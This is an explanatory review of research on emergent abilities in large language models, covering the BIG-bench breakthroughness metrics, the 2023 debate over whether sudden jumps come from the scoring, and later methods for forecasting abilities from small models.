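The scale at which written steps start to help also depends heavily on how the model learned to write them. The scratchpad first helped a model of 40 million parameters (57 million in the paper's own list of models), which had used about 1,500 times less training compute than the LaMDA that first gained from chain of thought. Researchers had fine-tuned the small model to write those particular steps, whereas the large one had to pick up the method from a prompt. Column addition is also a much narrower task than word problems, so the comparison is imperfect. Still, it suggests that scale was needed mostly to work out from a few examples what sort of steps to write, and much less to carry them out.

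Explanations placed after the answers did not help LaMDA in the chain-of-thought paper's controls, but the last row shows that they did help Gopher at 280 billion parameters, on a different set of tasks. A large enough model can apparently learn something from human explanations without writing any of its own, so a gain from worked examples does not always come from feeding outputs back into generation.

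Wei and colleagues tentatively suggest why scale might matter for tasks with many steps. If a problem takes *l* steps, each depending on the one before, the number of layers a model needs to solve it in one forward pass may grow at least in proportion to *l*, and larger models generally have more layers. A model can also carry out the same sequence of operations by writing the steps down, which would explain why a task can seem to require scale in one test and feedback in another.

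### How BIG-bench measured a breakthrough

BIG-bench supplied about half of Wei's 137 cases. It contains 204 tasks, from 450 authors at 132 institutions, chosen to be too hard for the models of the time. One of those authors writes in *Artificial Scientific Discovery* (2024) that tasks drawing on knowledge or memorisation improved gradually, while those with several steps or brittle scoring tended to improve abruptly once models reached a particular size.

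To put numbers on this, the benchmark's authors defined two scores, which Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, set out as follows. Sort the models by size, let yᵢ be the performance of the i-th model, and let dᵢ = yᵢ₊₁ − yᵢ be the change from one model to the next. Overall improvement is

I = sign(position of best score − position of worst score) × (best score − worst score)

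which is positive if the best model is larger than the worst. Then

linearity L = I / √(mean of dᵢ²)

breakthroughness B = I / √(median of dᵢ²)

One large jump in a curve raises the mean of the squared changes but hardly affects the median, so the curve gets low linearity and high breakthroughness.

Berti and colleagues give an example with four models that score 5%, 10%, 20% and 90%. The changes are 5, 10 and 70 points, and the overall improvement is 85 points. The median squared change is 100, and its square root is 10, so breakthroughness is 85/10, or 8.5. The mean squared change is 1,675, and its square root is about 41, so linearity is about 85/41, or 2.1. If the scores had climbed from 5% to 90% in three equal steps, both measures would have been 3.

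A serious weakness of breakthroughness, though, is that it can become enormous when the small models' scores barely differ. Scores of 5, 6, 5 and 90 give a value of 85. If the second score is 5.5 instead of 6, the value doubles to 170, although the jump to 90 is the same. The formulas also use model size only to put the models in order, so going from 13 to 175 billion parameters counts as one step, just like going from 6.7 to 13 billion.

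Berti and colleagues name three tasks with high breakthroughness: detecting figures of speech, identifying chemical elements, and "modified arithmetic". Other papers classify the first two differently. Wei and colleagues, two of whom sorted the tasks by eye, put chemical elements among the smoothly improving tasks. Xia, Artetxe and colleagues (2022), in *Training Trajectories of Language Models Across Scales*, applied the same two formulas to OPT, a family of models from Meta with 125 million to 175 billion parameters. They found the formulas insufficient and also checked the curves by hand. Figure-of-speech detection improved linearly, as did two other tasks that Wei and colleagues had labelled emergent. Two of the six tasks they classified as breakthroughs were ones that Wei and colleagues had called smooth.

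So whether a task "breaks through" depends partly on the model family and partly on who is looking at the graph. Wei and colleagues sorted 210 tasks and classed 67 as emergent and 58 as smoothly improving. No model beat chance on another 45, and the remaining 40 fitted none of these groups, for instance because they had too few questions.

"Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models" found no clear pattern in which kinds of task were emergent. The highest shares were in areas such as analogy, word senses and social reasoning, while arithmetic had a relatively low share, which surprised the researchers. On many tasks with several steps, performance stayed flat as models grew. Every model, including PaLM at 540 billion parameters, failed at multistep arithmetic and tracking shuffled objects when it answered without writing out steps, so scale alone had not produced those abilities by 2022.

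### The authors' own reservations

Wei and colleagues did not claim that any ability requires a fixed model size. On 14 BIG-bench tasks, PaLM with 62 billion parameters scored above chance, while GPT-3 with 175 billion and LaMDA with 137 billion did not, even though PaLM had used less training compute than either. Wei and colleagues suggest that PaLM benefited from better data, with more code and more languages than LaMDA's, and from design choices such as splitting numbers into single digits. Nobody tested these explanations separately, because retraining models of that size would have cost too much.

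Fine-tuning on instructions at first seemed to work only in models with at least 68 billion parameters, but this apparent threshold fell even faster. Another group soon got similar behaviour from an 11-billion-parameter model with a different architecture, and OpenAI used human feedback to train a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT whose answers people preferred to those of much larger models.

"Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models" also plots performance against perplexity, the exponential of the loss, to consider whether size is the right horizontal axis. Xia and colleagues provide better evidence because they had saved copies of the OPT models from throughout training. On 74 multiple-choice tasks from BIG-bench, small and large models with the same perplexity scored about equally well. The researchers scored answers by the probability the model gave them, without feeding any output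 back in. In this family, at least, larger models seem to have done better mainly because they had become better at predicting text. Models with the same perplexity might not score equally well if they come from families trained on different text.

The finding hardest to reconcile with the idea of a switch is in Wei and colleagues' appendix. They measured the loss on the correct answers, as well as the score, for six BIG-bench tasks on which LaMDA seemed to improve suddenly. If small models were learning nothing, the loss should have stayed flat too. On all six tasks it fell as the models grew, even at sizes where the score was still close to chance.

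Multiple-choice questions show how this can happen. Suppose a small model gives the right option a log-probability of −8 and a wrong one −7, and a larger model gives them −5 and −4. The larger model gives the right option a higher probability than the small model did, but it still chooses the wrong one. Wei and colleagues found that LaMDA's loss fell on right and wrong options together, and that accuracy rose substantially only when the two losses diverged. Xia and colleagues saw the same pattern in OPT.

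Wei and colleagues did not think scoring fully explained the jumps. Exact-match scoring, which gives no partial credit, can hide steady progress on long answers, but many of their cases were classification tasks, where the model only has to pick an option. They also tried partial-credit scores on three tasks with written answers, and the jumps remained. Finally, they argued that if the marking of final answers were the only cause, the quality of a model's intermediate steps should not suddenly improve as well.

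The classification tasks are the best argument for the 2022 claim. Each answer takes a single forward pass, so feeding outputs back into generation cannot have caused those jumps. The argument is less secure against the objection that the scoring produced the jumps, because multiple choice is also scored as all-or-nothing, as the log-probabilities above illustrate. *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) builds on this point and reports that over 92% of the hand-labelled BIG-bench cases used either exact match or multiple choice.

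In a later essay, *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities*, Wei gave other reasons the subject is important: these abilities are hard to extrapolate from smaller models, and nobody training a model on next-word prediction specifies them. Both could be true even if the underlying ability improves smoothly with scale.

### What became of the thresholds

The model sizes in the 2022 tables are out of date. At that time, models of about 7 billion parameters had average MMLU scores close to those from guessing, and good scores required 70 to 280 billion. Berti and colleagues describe a 2025 study in which Sun and Wang analysed 1,186 models from a public leaderboard. On the easier tests, which included MMLU and TruthfulQA, the benefit of extra size had levelled off by around 7 billion parameters. On a harder set of tests, with 4,569 models, it levelled off at around 84 billion.

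Sun and Wang found no sharp jump on any of the twelve tests. Their results show that models with 7 billion parameters now achieve most of the gains available from size on tests that once seemed to need ten or forty times as many parameters. The 2022 jumps may still have been real, because pooling models with different data and training would blur a jump that occurred at a different size in each family.

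Even smaller models can handle MMLU's format and some of its content. Zhao and colleagues took Qwen2.5-1.5B, Alibaba's 1.5-billion-parameter base model, and replaced its last attention layer and its output layer with random weights. They then retrained it 80 times on news text mixed with 10% MMLU training questions. Every run scored about chance or better, but none matched the original model. The original therefore scores above chance on a test for which the 2022 table gave GPT-3's threshold as 175 billion parameters, more than a hundred times its size. When they did the same with the half-billion-parameter version, the runs split into two groups. One scored at chance or above, and the other scored near zero because those models no longer gave a valid option.

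## The 2023 objection that sudden jumps come from the scoring

Wei and colleagues had found that small models could be improving while their scores stayed at chance. In 2023, Schaeffer and colleagues at Stanford turned this into a general objection. They argued that many of the reported jumps appeared because researchers gave no credit for partly correct answers, and that the same outputs would show gradual improvement with scale if they were scored with partial credit.

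### Why long answers seem to arrive all at once

Suppose an answer has *L* tokens and a model gets each one right with probability *p*. If mistakes are independent, the whole answer is right with probability *p*^*L*. The table applies this formula to four models, each with a higher *p* than the last.

| Chance that each token is right | All 5 tokens right | All 20 tokens right | Average wrong tokens in 5 |
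|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3% | 0.0001% | 2.5 |
| 0.7 | 17% | 0.08% | 1.5 |
| 0.9 | 59% | 12% | 0.5 |
| 0.99 | 95% | 82% | 0.05 |

The last column is the token edit distance, the number of tokens that must be inserted, deleted or replaced to correct the answer. If the model's only errors are substituted tokens, the distance averages *L*(1 − *p*), which falls in a straight line as *p* rises. For a five-token answer, raising *p* from 0.5 to 0.7 removes one mistake on average, and so does raising it from 0.7 to 0.9. Exact match, however, rises by 14 points over the first step and 42 points over the second.

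To bring in model size, Schaeffer and colleagues assume that the loss per token falls as a power law, (*c*/*N*)^*a*, where *c* and *a* are positive constants. They don't insist on this form and use it only as an illustration. The loss is −log *p*, so *p* = exp(−(*c*/*N*)^*a*), and

exact match ≈ *p*^*L* = exp(−*L*(*c*/*N*)^*a*)

edit distance ≈ *L*(1 − exp(−(*c*/*N*)^*a*))

Small test sets make the jump look sharper. The lowest score above zero on a 100-question test is 1%. If *p* is 0.3, a model gets five-token answers right about 0.24% of the time, so it will usually score zero on such a test. Having few large models to test also makes the jump look sharper, because the middle of the curve goes unmeasured.

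The formula also limits what the scoring can explain. On the usual logarithmic axis for model size, a longer answer moves the exact-match curve to the right without making it steeper, because *L*(*c*/*N*)^*a* equals (*c*′/*N*)^*a* with *c*′ = *cL*^(1/*a*). The steepness depends only on *a*, which is a property of the models. For any *L*, *a* must be about 0.93 to produce GPT-3's rise from 8% to 80% on three-digit addition between 13 and 175 billion parameters. Kaplan and colleagues' exponent for loss on ordinary text was 0.076, with which the same rise would need a model trillions of times larger. So the loss on the digits of sums must have been falling far faster as models grew than the loss on text in general.

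If each answer has three digits and the mistakes are independent, those scores and the 1% that Berti and colleagues give for the model with 6 billion parameters imply that the three models got about 22%, 43% and 93% of individual digits right, from smallest to largest. That climb is much steadier than the exact-match scores suggest, though still fast.

### What the product has to do with feedback

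Mistakes in a real answer are not independent, as Schaeffer and colleagues admit in a footnote. In a sum, one missed carry can spoil several digits. The argument still holds if *p* is replaced with *q*, which Zhao and Ren (2026) define in *Foundations of the Scaling Law* as the chance of getting a step right given that all the earlier steps were right. By the chain rule of probability, a task with *r* steps then succeeds with probability *q*^*r*, even if the steps are not independent. The success rate changes with *q* at a rate of *rq*^(*r*−1). For a task with five steps, one more percentage point of *q* adds 0.3 points to the success rate when *q* is 0.5 and 3.3 points when it is 0.9.

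The product comes from requiring every token to be right, so the phrase "given that all the earlier steps were right" does not imply that feedback causes the jump. A model that writes a long answer does take its earlier tokens back in as input, but the same product appears when testers supply the correct answer themselves and measure its probability in one forward pass. Once a model has written a wrong token, exact match is zero whatever it writes next, so this score can't measure any damage that the mistake does to later tokens. Edit distance can, because a model whose wrong first digit leads to further errors will make more mistakes than *L*(1 − *p*) predicts. A smooth gain per token can therefore look like a sudden ability to write long answers, although no new ability has come from feeding tokens back in.

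The same arithmetic may explain part of the threshold for chain of thought. If a model gets 17% of five-step word problems right when it answers directly, writing out the steps will help only if *q*^5 is above 17%, where *q* is the chance of getting each step right. That requires a *q* above about 0.7. Below that, the model does better answering directly. In a family of models whose *q* rises steadily through 0.7, chain of thought would seem to start helping suddenly. This is a rough calculation, because models sometimes correct a wrong step or reach the right answer in spite of it.

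Chain of thought is worse than direct answering in small models and much better in large ones, which Wei cites as a sign of qualitative change. Steady improvement in single steps would produce the same crossover. But the scoring cannot explain why written steps help at all. PaLM's GSM8K scores with and without written steps both count correct final answers to the same questions, so the large difference between them does not come from a change of metric.

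### Three tests of the argument

Schaeffer and colleagues first tested the four sizes of GPT-3 and InstructGPT then publicly available from OpenAI, with 350 million, 1.3 billion, 6.7 billion and 175 billion parameters. The models multiplied pairs of two-digit numbers and added pairs of four-digit numbers after seeing two solved examples. On answers of four or five digits, the largest model seemed to acquire the ability suddenly when scored by exact match, which requires every digit to be right. When the researchers rescored the same outputs by edit distance, the improvement with size was gradual. When they generated enough additional test questions, even the smallest model scored above chance on exact match, and accuracy fell roughly geometrically as answers got longer, as the formula predicts.

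Berti and colleagues object that the edit-distance curves are not especially smooth, and that the graph with the extra questions has a logarithmic vertical axis, which makes any jump look smaller. Even on that graph, accuracy on the longer answers goes from under 10% to nearly 100% at the largest size. This is a fair criticism of the claim that the jumps "evaporate", but it does not affect the other finding, that small models had some of the ability all along. The 2022 definition requires the ability to be absent in smaller models, so a success rate of even a fraction of a percent does not meet it.

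For their second test, Schaeffer and colleagues used the breakthroughness formula to look for jumps in BIG-bench. At most five of the tasks' 39 preferred metrics showed any. In Wei's hand-labelled list, jumps appeared under four metrics, and exact match and multiple choice accounted for nearly all the cases. This is weaker evidence if most BIG-bench tasks use those two metrics, because most jumps would then occur under them whatever the cause.

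The formula's cut-off matters too. According to Berti and colleagues, the survey counted a curve as emergent only if it scored above 100. They would count anything above 20, and think that even their four-model example, which scores 8.5, contains a jump. Schaeffer and colleagues raise a statistical worry of their own: with at least 220 tasks, about 40 metrics and about 10 model families, some curves will jump by chance. (They put the number of combinations at around a million, but their figures multiply to 88,000.)

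As part of the survey, the researchers also rescored LaMDA, whose outputs were public. On multiple-choice tasks where LaMDA's performance seemed to jump, they replaced the all-or-nothing mark with the Brier score, which measures the squared error of the model's probabilities. If a model's probability for the right one of two options rises from 0.45 to 0.55, its mark goes from 0 to 1, but its squared error only falls from 0.30 to 0.20. Under the Brier score, the jumps disappeared. Berti and colleagues point out that the comparison covered only three tasks, and that performance on one of them, matching Swahili proverbs with English ones, had not jumped under the original score either.

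In their third test, Schaeffer and colleagues deliberately created jumps in vision models, where nobody had reported any. They trained small networks to compress and reconstruct photographs, and the average error fell smoothly as the networks grew. When they instead scored the networks by the share of photographs whose error was below a fixed cut-off, a sharp jump appeared. They got a similar result with transformers that classified handwritten characters, by giving credit only if the model got every character in a set right. These experiments show that a score can create a jump where the underlying improvement is smooth, but not that this happened in any particular case from 2022.

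Schaeffer and colleagues later became more cautious. In their May 2023 preprint, they called the choice of metric "likely wholly responsible" for emergent abilities. In the final version, they called it "possibly responsible for some claimed emergent abilities" and added that other abilities may really appear abruptly.

### Partial credit for a wrong sum

Wei's main reply was that people want correct answers. Someone who asks a chatbot for 15 + 23 wants 38, and 37 is little help even though it is close. Quanta Magazine's *How Quickly Do Large Language Models Learn Unexpected Skills?* gives an example for the Stanford side, in which 376 seems a much better answer to 100 + 278 than −9.34.

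Edit distance can detect whether models were getting more digits right before they got whole sums right, which is all Schaeffer and colleagues need it to do. It is a poor measure of accuracy in arithmetic, though, because it doesn't measure how close two numbers are. Berti and colleagues give the sum 4237 + 5487 = 9724. A model that answers 2724 has only one digit wrong but is off by 7,000.

The dispute is partly about what "ability" means. In the blog post *Emergent abilities and grokking*, on Windows on Theory, the computer scientist Boaz Barak compares a model to an athlete learning to jump a one-metre hurdle. The height of the jump increases steadily with training, while the chance of clearing the hurdle rises quickly from almost zero to almost 100%. Both measurements are accurate, but Barak thinks many real tasks are like clearing the hurdle, especially those with long chains of reasoning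 in which one bad step can ruin everything after it.

Barak adds that nobody may know how to break a task into steps before a model has solved it. This is a serious problem for anyone who hopes to use smooth scores as a warning. Addition can obviously be scored digit by digit, but it's much less clear what should earn partial credit when the task is to find a flaw in a large program.

Wei also argued that a smooth score would be valuable if researchers could use it to predict, from small models alone, the size at which exact match would rise sharply. Wei had seen no substantial evidence that they could. Tianshi Li, a computer scientist at Northeastern University, similarly told Quanta Magazine that the abilities are still unpredictable because the Stanford paper does not explain how to predict which metrics will show an abrupt improvement, or when. Researchers who have already seen a jump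 can usually find a score that makes it look gradual, but the 2023 paper did not test whether that score would have helped them predict the jump beforehand.

### Probability on the wrong options

Schaeffer took up the question of prediction with a larger group. Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, studied five families of open models on twelve multiple-choice benchmarks. A multiple-choice mark starts from the log-probability of the correct answer and reaches right or wrong in stages:

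1. Convert the log-probability into a probability.
2. Divide it by the total probability of all the options, so that the options add up to 1.
3. Give a mark of 1 if the correct option has the highest share, and 0 otherwise.

At each stage, they calculated how closely the result for each question correlated with training compute. On ARC Challenge, the correlation between compute and the log-probability of the correct answer was above 0.75 for about 90% of the questions. After the division in step 2, it was above 0.75 for only 40%. Marking answers right or wrong reduced the correlations further.

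Most of the loss of predictability therefore happens when the wrong options enter the calculation, before anyone marks the answer right or wrong. Suppose a model gives the correct one of four options a probability of 0.4. If it spreads the other 0.6 evenly, each wrong option gets 0.2 and the model answers correctly. If it puts the whole 0.6 on one wrong option, it answers incorrectly.

Averaging over many questions does not solve the problem, because shifts in probability between wrong options matter only when one of them is close in probability to the correct option. Schaeffer and colleagues found that larger models tend to put more probability on both the correct and the wrong options, presumably because they have learned what an answer looks like. But for any given probability of the correct option, the probability of the wrong ones could vary by several orders of magnitude. Schaeffer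 and colleagues suggest predicting the probability of every option separately for each question, but leave open whether anyone can do this accurately enough.

This considerably changes the advice of the 2023 paper, which offered the Brier score as a way to remove jumps in multiple-choice results. A continuous score can remove a jump from a graph without making the result predictable. In the 2024 experiments, the Brier score followed compute better than accuracy did, but it could not restore the predictability lost in step 2 because it also depends on the wrong options.

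Later attempts at prediction have had mixed results. In *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025) tested models with up to 17 billion parameters. They found that the logarithm of accuracy on several popular benchmarks follows a simple power law in training compute if the ratio of training tokens to parameters stays fixed. This power law has the same form as the exact-match formula above, and it extrapolated better than predicting the loss first and then the accuracy from the loss. *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* (2025) extends such forecasts to written answers, including those on GSM8K, scored by whether any of *k* attempts is correct.

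In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) re-examined existing data and found that only 39% of cases closely fitted a linear scaling law, and that apparently harmless changes to an experiment could alter the trend completely. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) concludes that well-chosen metrics reduce the irregularity but do not eliminate it. Wei's demand for a forecast has therefore been met for some benchmarks, mostly with models far smaller than the largest ones, but it would be rash to assume that the next benchmark will be predictable.

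### Jumps that remain under smooth scores

If compounding alone caused the jumps, accuracy on tasks with one-token answers would never rise suddenly, since *p*^1 is *p*. Alex Tamkin, a researcher at Anthropic, told Quanta Magazine that the literature still shows discontinuities in one-step predictions and under continuous metrics.

*Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) provides the most direct evidence on multiple-choice tests. Du and colleagues trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on the same mixture of English and Chinese text and tested them throughout training. On MMLU and C-Eval, a Chinese exam benchmark, all three sizes stayed at chance until their training loss had fallen to about 2.2, then began to improve. The average probability of the correct option was just as flat before that point and rose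 after it. RACE, a reading test that also uses multiple choice with solved examples in the prompt, improved from the start. All-or-nothing marking therefore can't explain why MMLU stayed flat, because RACE was marked the same way.

The Brier score improved before the loss reached 2.2, which is consistent with the Stanford position, but Du and colleagues warn that this need not mean the models were getting better at the task. For example, on a question with four options, a model that puts all its confidence in one option at random has an average Brier score of 1.5 (lower is better), while a model that gives each option a probability of 25% scores 0.75. Both models are guessing, and the second scores better only because it is not overconfident. The smooth Brier curves for LaMDA in the 2023 paper could partly reflect the same effect.

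Still, Du and colleagues found that scores stayed flat and then climbed gradually, rather than jumping suddenly. A forecast based on the flat part would have missed the climb.

The question format may also partly explain the flat part. *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases* (2026) followed a set of facts through one training run. The model could complete sentences with them after about 70,000 steps but needed about 99,000 to pick them out in multiple-choice questions, even though picking an answer is usually thought easier than producing one. Between those two points, the model would score poorly on a multiple-choice test under any metric, smooth or not, because it has learned the facts but can't yet use the format.

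*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) avoids both long answers and lists of options. Baherwani, Chen and colleagues gave small open models a prompt with one correct next token, such as the continuation of a repeated sequence, and tracked that token's probability during training. The probability stayed very low, then rose sharply between one saved copy of the model and the next. Neither compounding nor wrong options can explain this jump, but it occurred on single prompts during training, not between model sizes. Zhao and colleagues likewise found that repeated training runs split into distinct groups on MMLU even when they measured loss instead of accuracy.

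### Which of the 2022 cases the objection explains

The objection is most convincing for GPT-3's arithmetic. The answers were several digits long and had to be entirely correct, and there were few model sizes to test. Scoring by edit distance and using larger test sets each revealed progress that exact match had hidden. But no choice of score can explain how quickly the models learned to get single digits right.

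For other written answers, the result depends on the task. Wei shows that the loss on "modified arithmetic" is somewhat smoother than the score, as the objection implies. But on a task that asks for English words in phonetic symbols, the loss also has a large kink. Loss is measured on every token and has no cut-off, so the change must be in the models' predictions.

The argument has to be different for classification tasks, because they have no long answer in which mistakes can accumulate. On these tasks, the scoring can hide progress only if the correct option is becoming more probable relative to the wrong ones but is not yet the most probable. A falling loss on the correct answer doesn't show this, because LaMDA's loss fell on the wrong options too. The small models may have been learning what kind of answer the question called for, but not yet which answer was correct. The review *Understanding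 AI from the Inside* (2026) therefore accepts the choice of metric as the explanation for some of the reported cases and rejects it for the rest.

Wei also points to tasks on which performance worsens over several model sizes before it suddenly improves. Compounding cannot produce that pattern, because if *p* rises with every increase in size, so does *p*^*L*, however long the answer is. The initial drop means either that the models' predictions of the correct answer got worse for a while, or that they temporarily gave a wrong option more probability.

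## Finding an ability in models too small to show it, 2023 to 2026

A model that scores zero on a test may lack the ability entirely, or may have too little of it for the test to detect. Schaeffer and colleagues found that the smallest GPT-3 had some arithmetic ability, which became measurable once they tested it on enough problems. Wei and colleagues had expected that better data or training might allow smaller models to gain some of the abilities they called emergent. From 2023, several groups developed ways to measure abilities in models that seemed too small to have them, partly to learn where an ability starts and partly to forecast when future models would show it.

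### Sampling until an answer is right

The simplest method is to keep sampling answers to a question until *r* of them are correct. If that takes *K* samples, the estimated success rate is *r*/*K*. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2023) introduced this method, called PassUntil, in *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation*. They set *r* to 1 or 2 and gave up on a question after about 100,000 samples.

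Suppose a small model solves any problem of a given type once in 10,000 attempts, a larger one once in 100, and a third half the time. On a test of 100 questions with one attempt each, the small model will score zero 99 times out of 100. The second will get one question right on average, and the third about 50. On a graph of these scores, the ability seems to arrive with the third model. PassUntil would need around 10,000 samples per question for the first model and 100 for the second, and would show that the success rate had already risen a hundredfold between them.

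The method requires a lot of sampling (a million answers for the small model in this example), and its estimates are rough. With *r* = 1, a lucky early success inflates the estimate so much that, at a true rate of 1 in 10,000, it averages about nine times the true rate. With *r* = 2, it averages about twice the true rate. This bias hardly matters for showing that a rate is above zero, but it does matter for fitting a curve.

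A success at such low rates could also be a lucky guess. In one of the tests, Emoji Movie, the model has to name the film that a row of emoji stands for. Hu and colleagues removed films whose titles are common words, such as "It", because a model could produce them by chance. The method fails altogether on multiple-choice questions, because guessing gets one in four right and hides any small gain.

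Each attempt starts again from the same prompt, so no attempt can build on an earlier one. PassUntil therefore measures an ability that includes feedback within an answer but not between answers. (Researchers later used repeated sampling to compare base models with reinforcement-trained ones.)

Hu and colleagues then tried to forecast a score. They trained two series of models with 0.03 to 2.4 billion parameters, one on code and one on code mixed with general text. If success rates follow the exact-match formula from the scoring argument of 2023, exp(−*cN*^−*α*), then log(−log(success rate)) plotted against log *N* should be a straight line. They fitted the models up to 1.5 billion parameters and extrapolated to the largest, both for each test as a whole and question by question. The question-by-question forecasts also used the loss on the correct answer, to help with questions the small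 models almost never solved.

| Test | Forecast for whole test | Forecast by question | Actual score |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval (short programs), code series | 6.550% | 5.987% | 5.990% |
| HumanEval, mixed series | 5.191% | 4.402% | 4.279% |
| Date Understanding, mixed series | 0.377% | 0.352% | 0.346% |
| Emoji Movie, mixed series | 0.238% | 0.311% | 0.261% |

The forecast missed the true value by 0.05% in the first row, which the paper's abstract highlights, and by 19% in the last. It also extrapolated only a short distance. The largest model had 1.6 times as many parameters as the next largest and, because the number of training tokens grew in proportion, about 2.6 times the training compute. The experiment more firmly establishes that scores of a fraction of a percent, which an ordinary test would record as zero, can follow a regular curve.

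Hu and colleagues also ran eight BIG-bench tasks in which the examples in the prompt follow deliberately odd patterns. On five of them, improvement sped up as models grew, so a straight line through the small models' results would have given too low a forecast. On the other three, some of the smallest models never succeeded in 100,000 tries. The need to get several steps right can't explain the speed-up. They prove that if each step follows the power law, improvement on a chain of steps slows as models grow, because the hardest step ends up limiting progress. They suggest that a model may contain several mechanisms for the same task, with a faster-improving one taking over at larger sizes, but their only evidence is that a curve based on this idea fits the scores better.

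### Fine-tuning a small model to forecast a larger one

Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, found a method that also works on multiple-choice tests. They used OpenLLaMA, a family of open models with 3, 7 and 13 billion parameters, and saved copies from throughout training. Fine-tuning a model on a task let weaker models rise above chance, and more fine-tuning examples moved the threshold further down. The forecast runs this trend backwards, towards a model that has had no fine-tuning at all:

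1. Fine-tune copies of a small model on different numbers of examples, *D*, down to a few hundred.
2. For each *D*, find the pretraining loss *E* at which scores start to rise. The fitted curve is score = *A* · max(*E* − *L*, 0) + *B*, where *L* is the model's loss, *B* is the flat level before the threshold and *A* is the slope after it.
3. Describe how the threshold moves with *E*(*D*) = *k*(log *D*)^*α* + *C*.
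4. Set *D* to the handful of examples in an ordinary prompt and read off *E*.

In practice they fitted all the constants together. They used only copies of the 3-billion model, which scored at or near chance when prompted, and checked the result against the 7- and 13-billion models. On all four tests the forecast came within 0.1 nats of the true threshold (a nat is the unit of loss when the logarithms are natural ones). They then withheld the better copies to see how early a forecast could succeed:

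| Test | How much more compute the first model past the threshold used |
|---|---|
| MMLU | 4.3 times |
| GSM8K | 3.9 times |
| CoLA (is this sentence grammatical?) | 2.3 times |
| CommonsenseQA | 1.9 times |

These ranges are short compared with the gaps in training compute between models in the 2022 claims. GPT-3 with 175 billion parameters took about 13 times as much training compute as the 13-billion version, so a forecast extending to 4.3 times the smaller model's compute would not have reached the larger one.

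The margin of 0.1 nats can also cover a larger difference in model size than it seems to. Snell and colleagues made one forecast about stronger models, for APPS, a set of difficult programming problems on which Meta's LLaMA 2 models scored 0.04% at 7 and 13 billion parameters and 0.16% at 70 billion. They put the threshold at about 325 billion parameters, with a range from 250 to 500 billion. A model at that threshold would have a loss only 0.15 nats lower than the 70-billion model's. Loss falls faster with size among smaller models, so the same margin covers a smaller difference in size there. Nobody can check the forecast, because the LLaMA 2 family stops at 70 billion.

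It is unclear whether fine-tuning on a few hundred examples brings out an ability the small model already had or teaches it a new one, and Snell and colleagues leave the question open. Some of the gain from fine-tuning is trivial, since a model that always gives the most common answer in GSM8K's training set gets 2.6% of the test right. Snell and colleagues treated that kind of gain as a separate constant. On MMLU the answer is a single letter, so at least there the threshold moved without the model writing any intermediate steps.

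### Measuring the threshold in loss

Snell and colleagues located thresholds by loss, following Du and colleagues, whose models of three sizes all began to improve on MMLU at a loss of about 2.2. Du and colleagues proposed changing the definition accordingly: an ability is emergent if models with higher pretraining loss lack it and models with lower loss have it. The old thresholds in model size then follow from the new one. If the number of training tokens is fixed and loss falls with size as L(*N*) = *L*∞ + (*N*₀/*N*)^*α*, a model reaches a threshold loss *η* at

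*N* = *N*₀(*η* − *L*∞)^(−1/*α*)

A smaller model can reach the same loss if it is trained on more data. Du and colleagues' 1.5-billion-parameter model, trained on 3 trillion tokens, passed the threshold, while 28 models with up to 6 billion parameters, trained on at most 500 billion tokens, stayed close to chance. At the usual estimate of 6 FLOP per parameter per token, training the 1.5-billion-parameter model took about 2.7 × 10²² FLOP. That is less than a tenth of the compute used to train the GPT-3 model that Wei and colleagues recorded as the first in its family to score above chance on MMLU.

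This tells a developer how far a model is from a threshold that another model has already crossed. It gives no help with an ability that no model has shown, because nobody knows *η* in advance. Nor is 2.2 a constant of nature. Loss depends on the training text and on how the tokenizer divides it, so the values for two differently trained models aren't comparable. Snell and colleagues ran into this with a second version of OpenLLaMA, trained on different text. When they measured both versions on the same held-out web pages, the second began to improve on MMLU at a higher loss than the first. (Their fine-tuning method did forecast the order correctly.)

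Scores on GSM8K and a Chinese translation of it also began to improve at a loss of about 2.2. Du and colleagues tested these word problems with chain of thought, whereas MMLU and C-Eval need only a letter, so writing out steps did not let models start improving at a higher loss than they did on the exam questions. They did not test the word problems without written steps, so it is unclear how much the steps helped once a model was past the threshold.

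### Easy and hard questions that cancel out

Until a model reaches the loss threshold, its MMLU score stays flat even though it gets steadily better at predicting text. Wu and Lo (2024), in *U-Shaped and Inverted-U Scaling Behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, suggest that the average is flat because scores rise on one group of questions while they fall on another.

One study tested 56 open models on MMLU's 14,042 questions and sorted the questions into ten groups by how much probability the smaller models gave the correct option. On the easiest questions, performance rose with scale, fell, then rose again and kept rising. On the hardest, it fell before it rose. If the average probability of the correct option drops from 45% to 40% on the easy questions while it climbs from 10% to 15% on an equal number of hard ones, the overall average stays at 27.5%. Once both groups are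 improving, the average rises sharply. Five BIG-bench tasks showed the pattern to varying degrees.

A physics question from the hardest group shows how a model can get worse before it gets better. It asks in which direction heat doesn't flow, according to the second law of thermodynamics. Small models assigned an average probability of 29% to "hot to cold without external energy" and only 18% to the right answer, "cold to hot without external energy". They seem to have answered as if "doesn't" were missing. A model that knows a little more physics will make this mistake more often, until it also learns to account for the negation.

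Sorting the questions by difficulty could produce some of the pattern by itself, although the explanation is attractive for questions like this one. Wu and Lo graded difficulty using the same small models whose curves they then plotted. Small models have arbitrary preferences, for instance for one position in the list of options, and a question looks easy if the preference matches the answer. As larger models lose these habits, scores will fall on the "easy" questions and rise on the "hard" ones, even if no question contains a trap. A fairer test would sort the questions with one set of small models and draw the curves with another.

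Wu and Lo turned the pattern into a forecasting procedure, which they call Slice-and-Sandwich:

1. Split the questions into easy, medium and hard, using only models below the threshold.
2. Fit a curve to the easy group (a fifth-degree polynomial) and another to the hard group (a quadratic).
3. Extend both curves to larger models and take their average.
4. Convert the result to accuracy, using the relation between the two measures in the small models.

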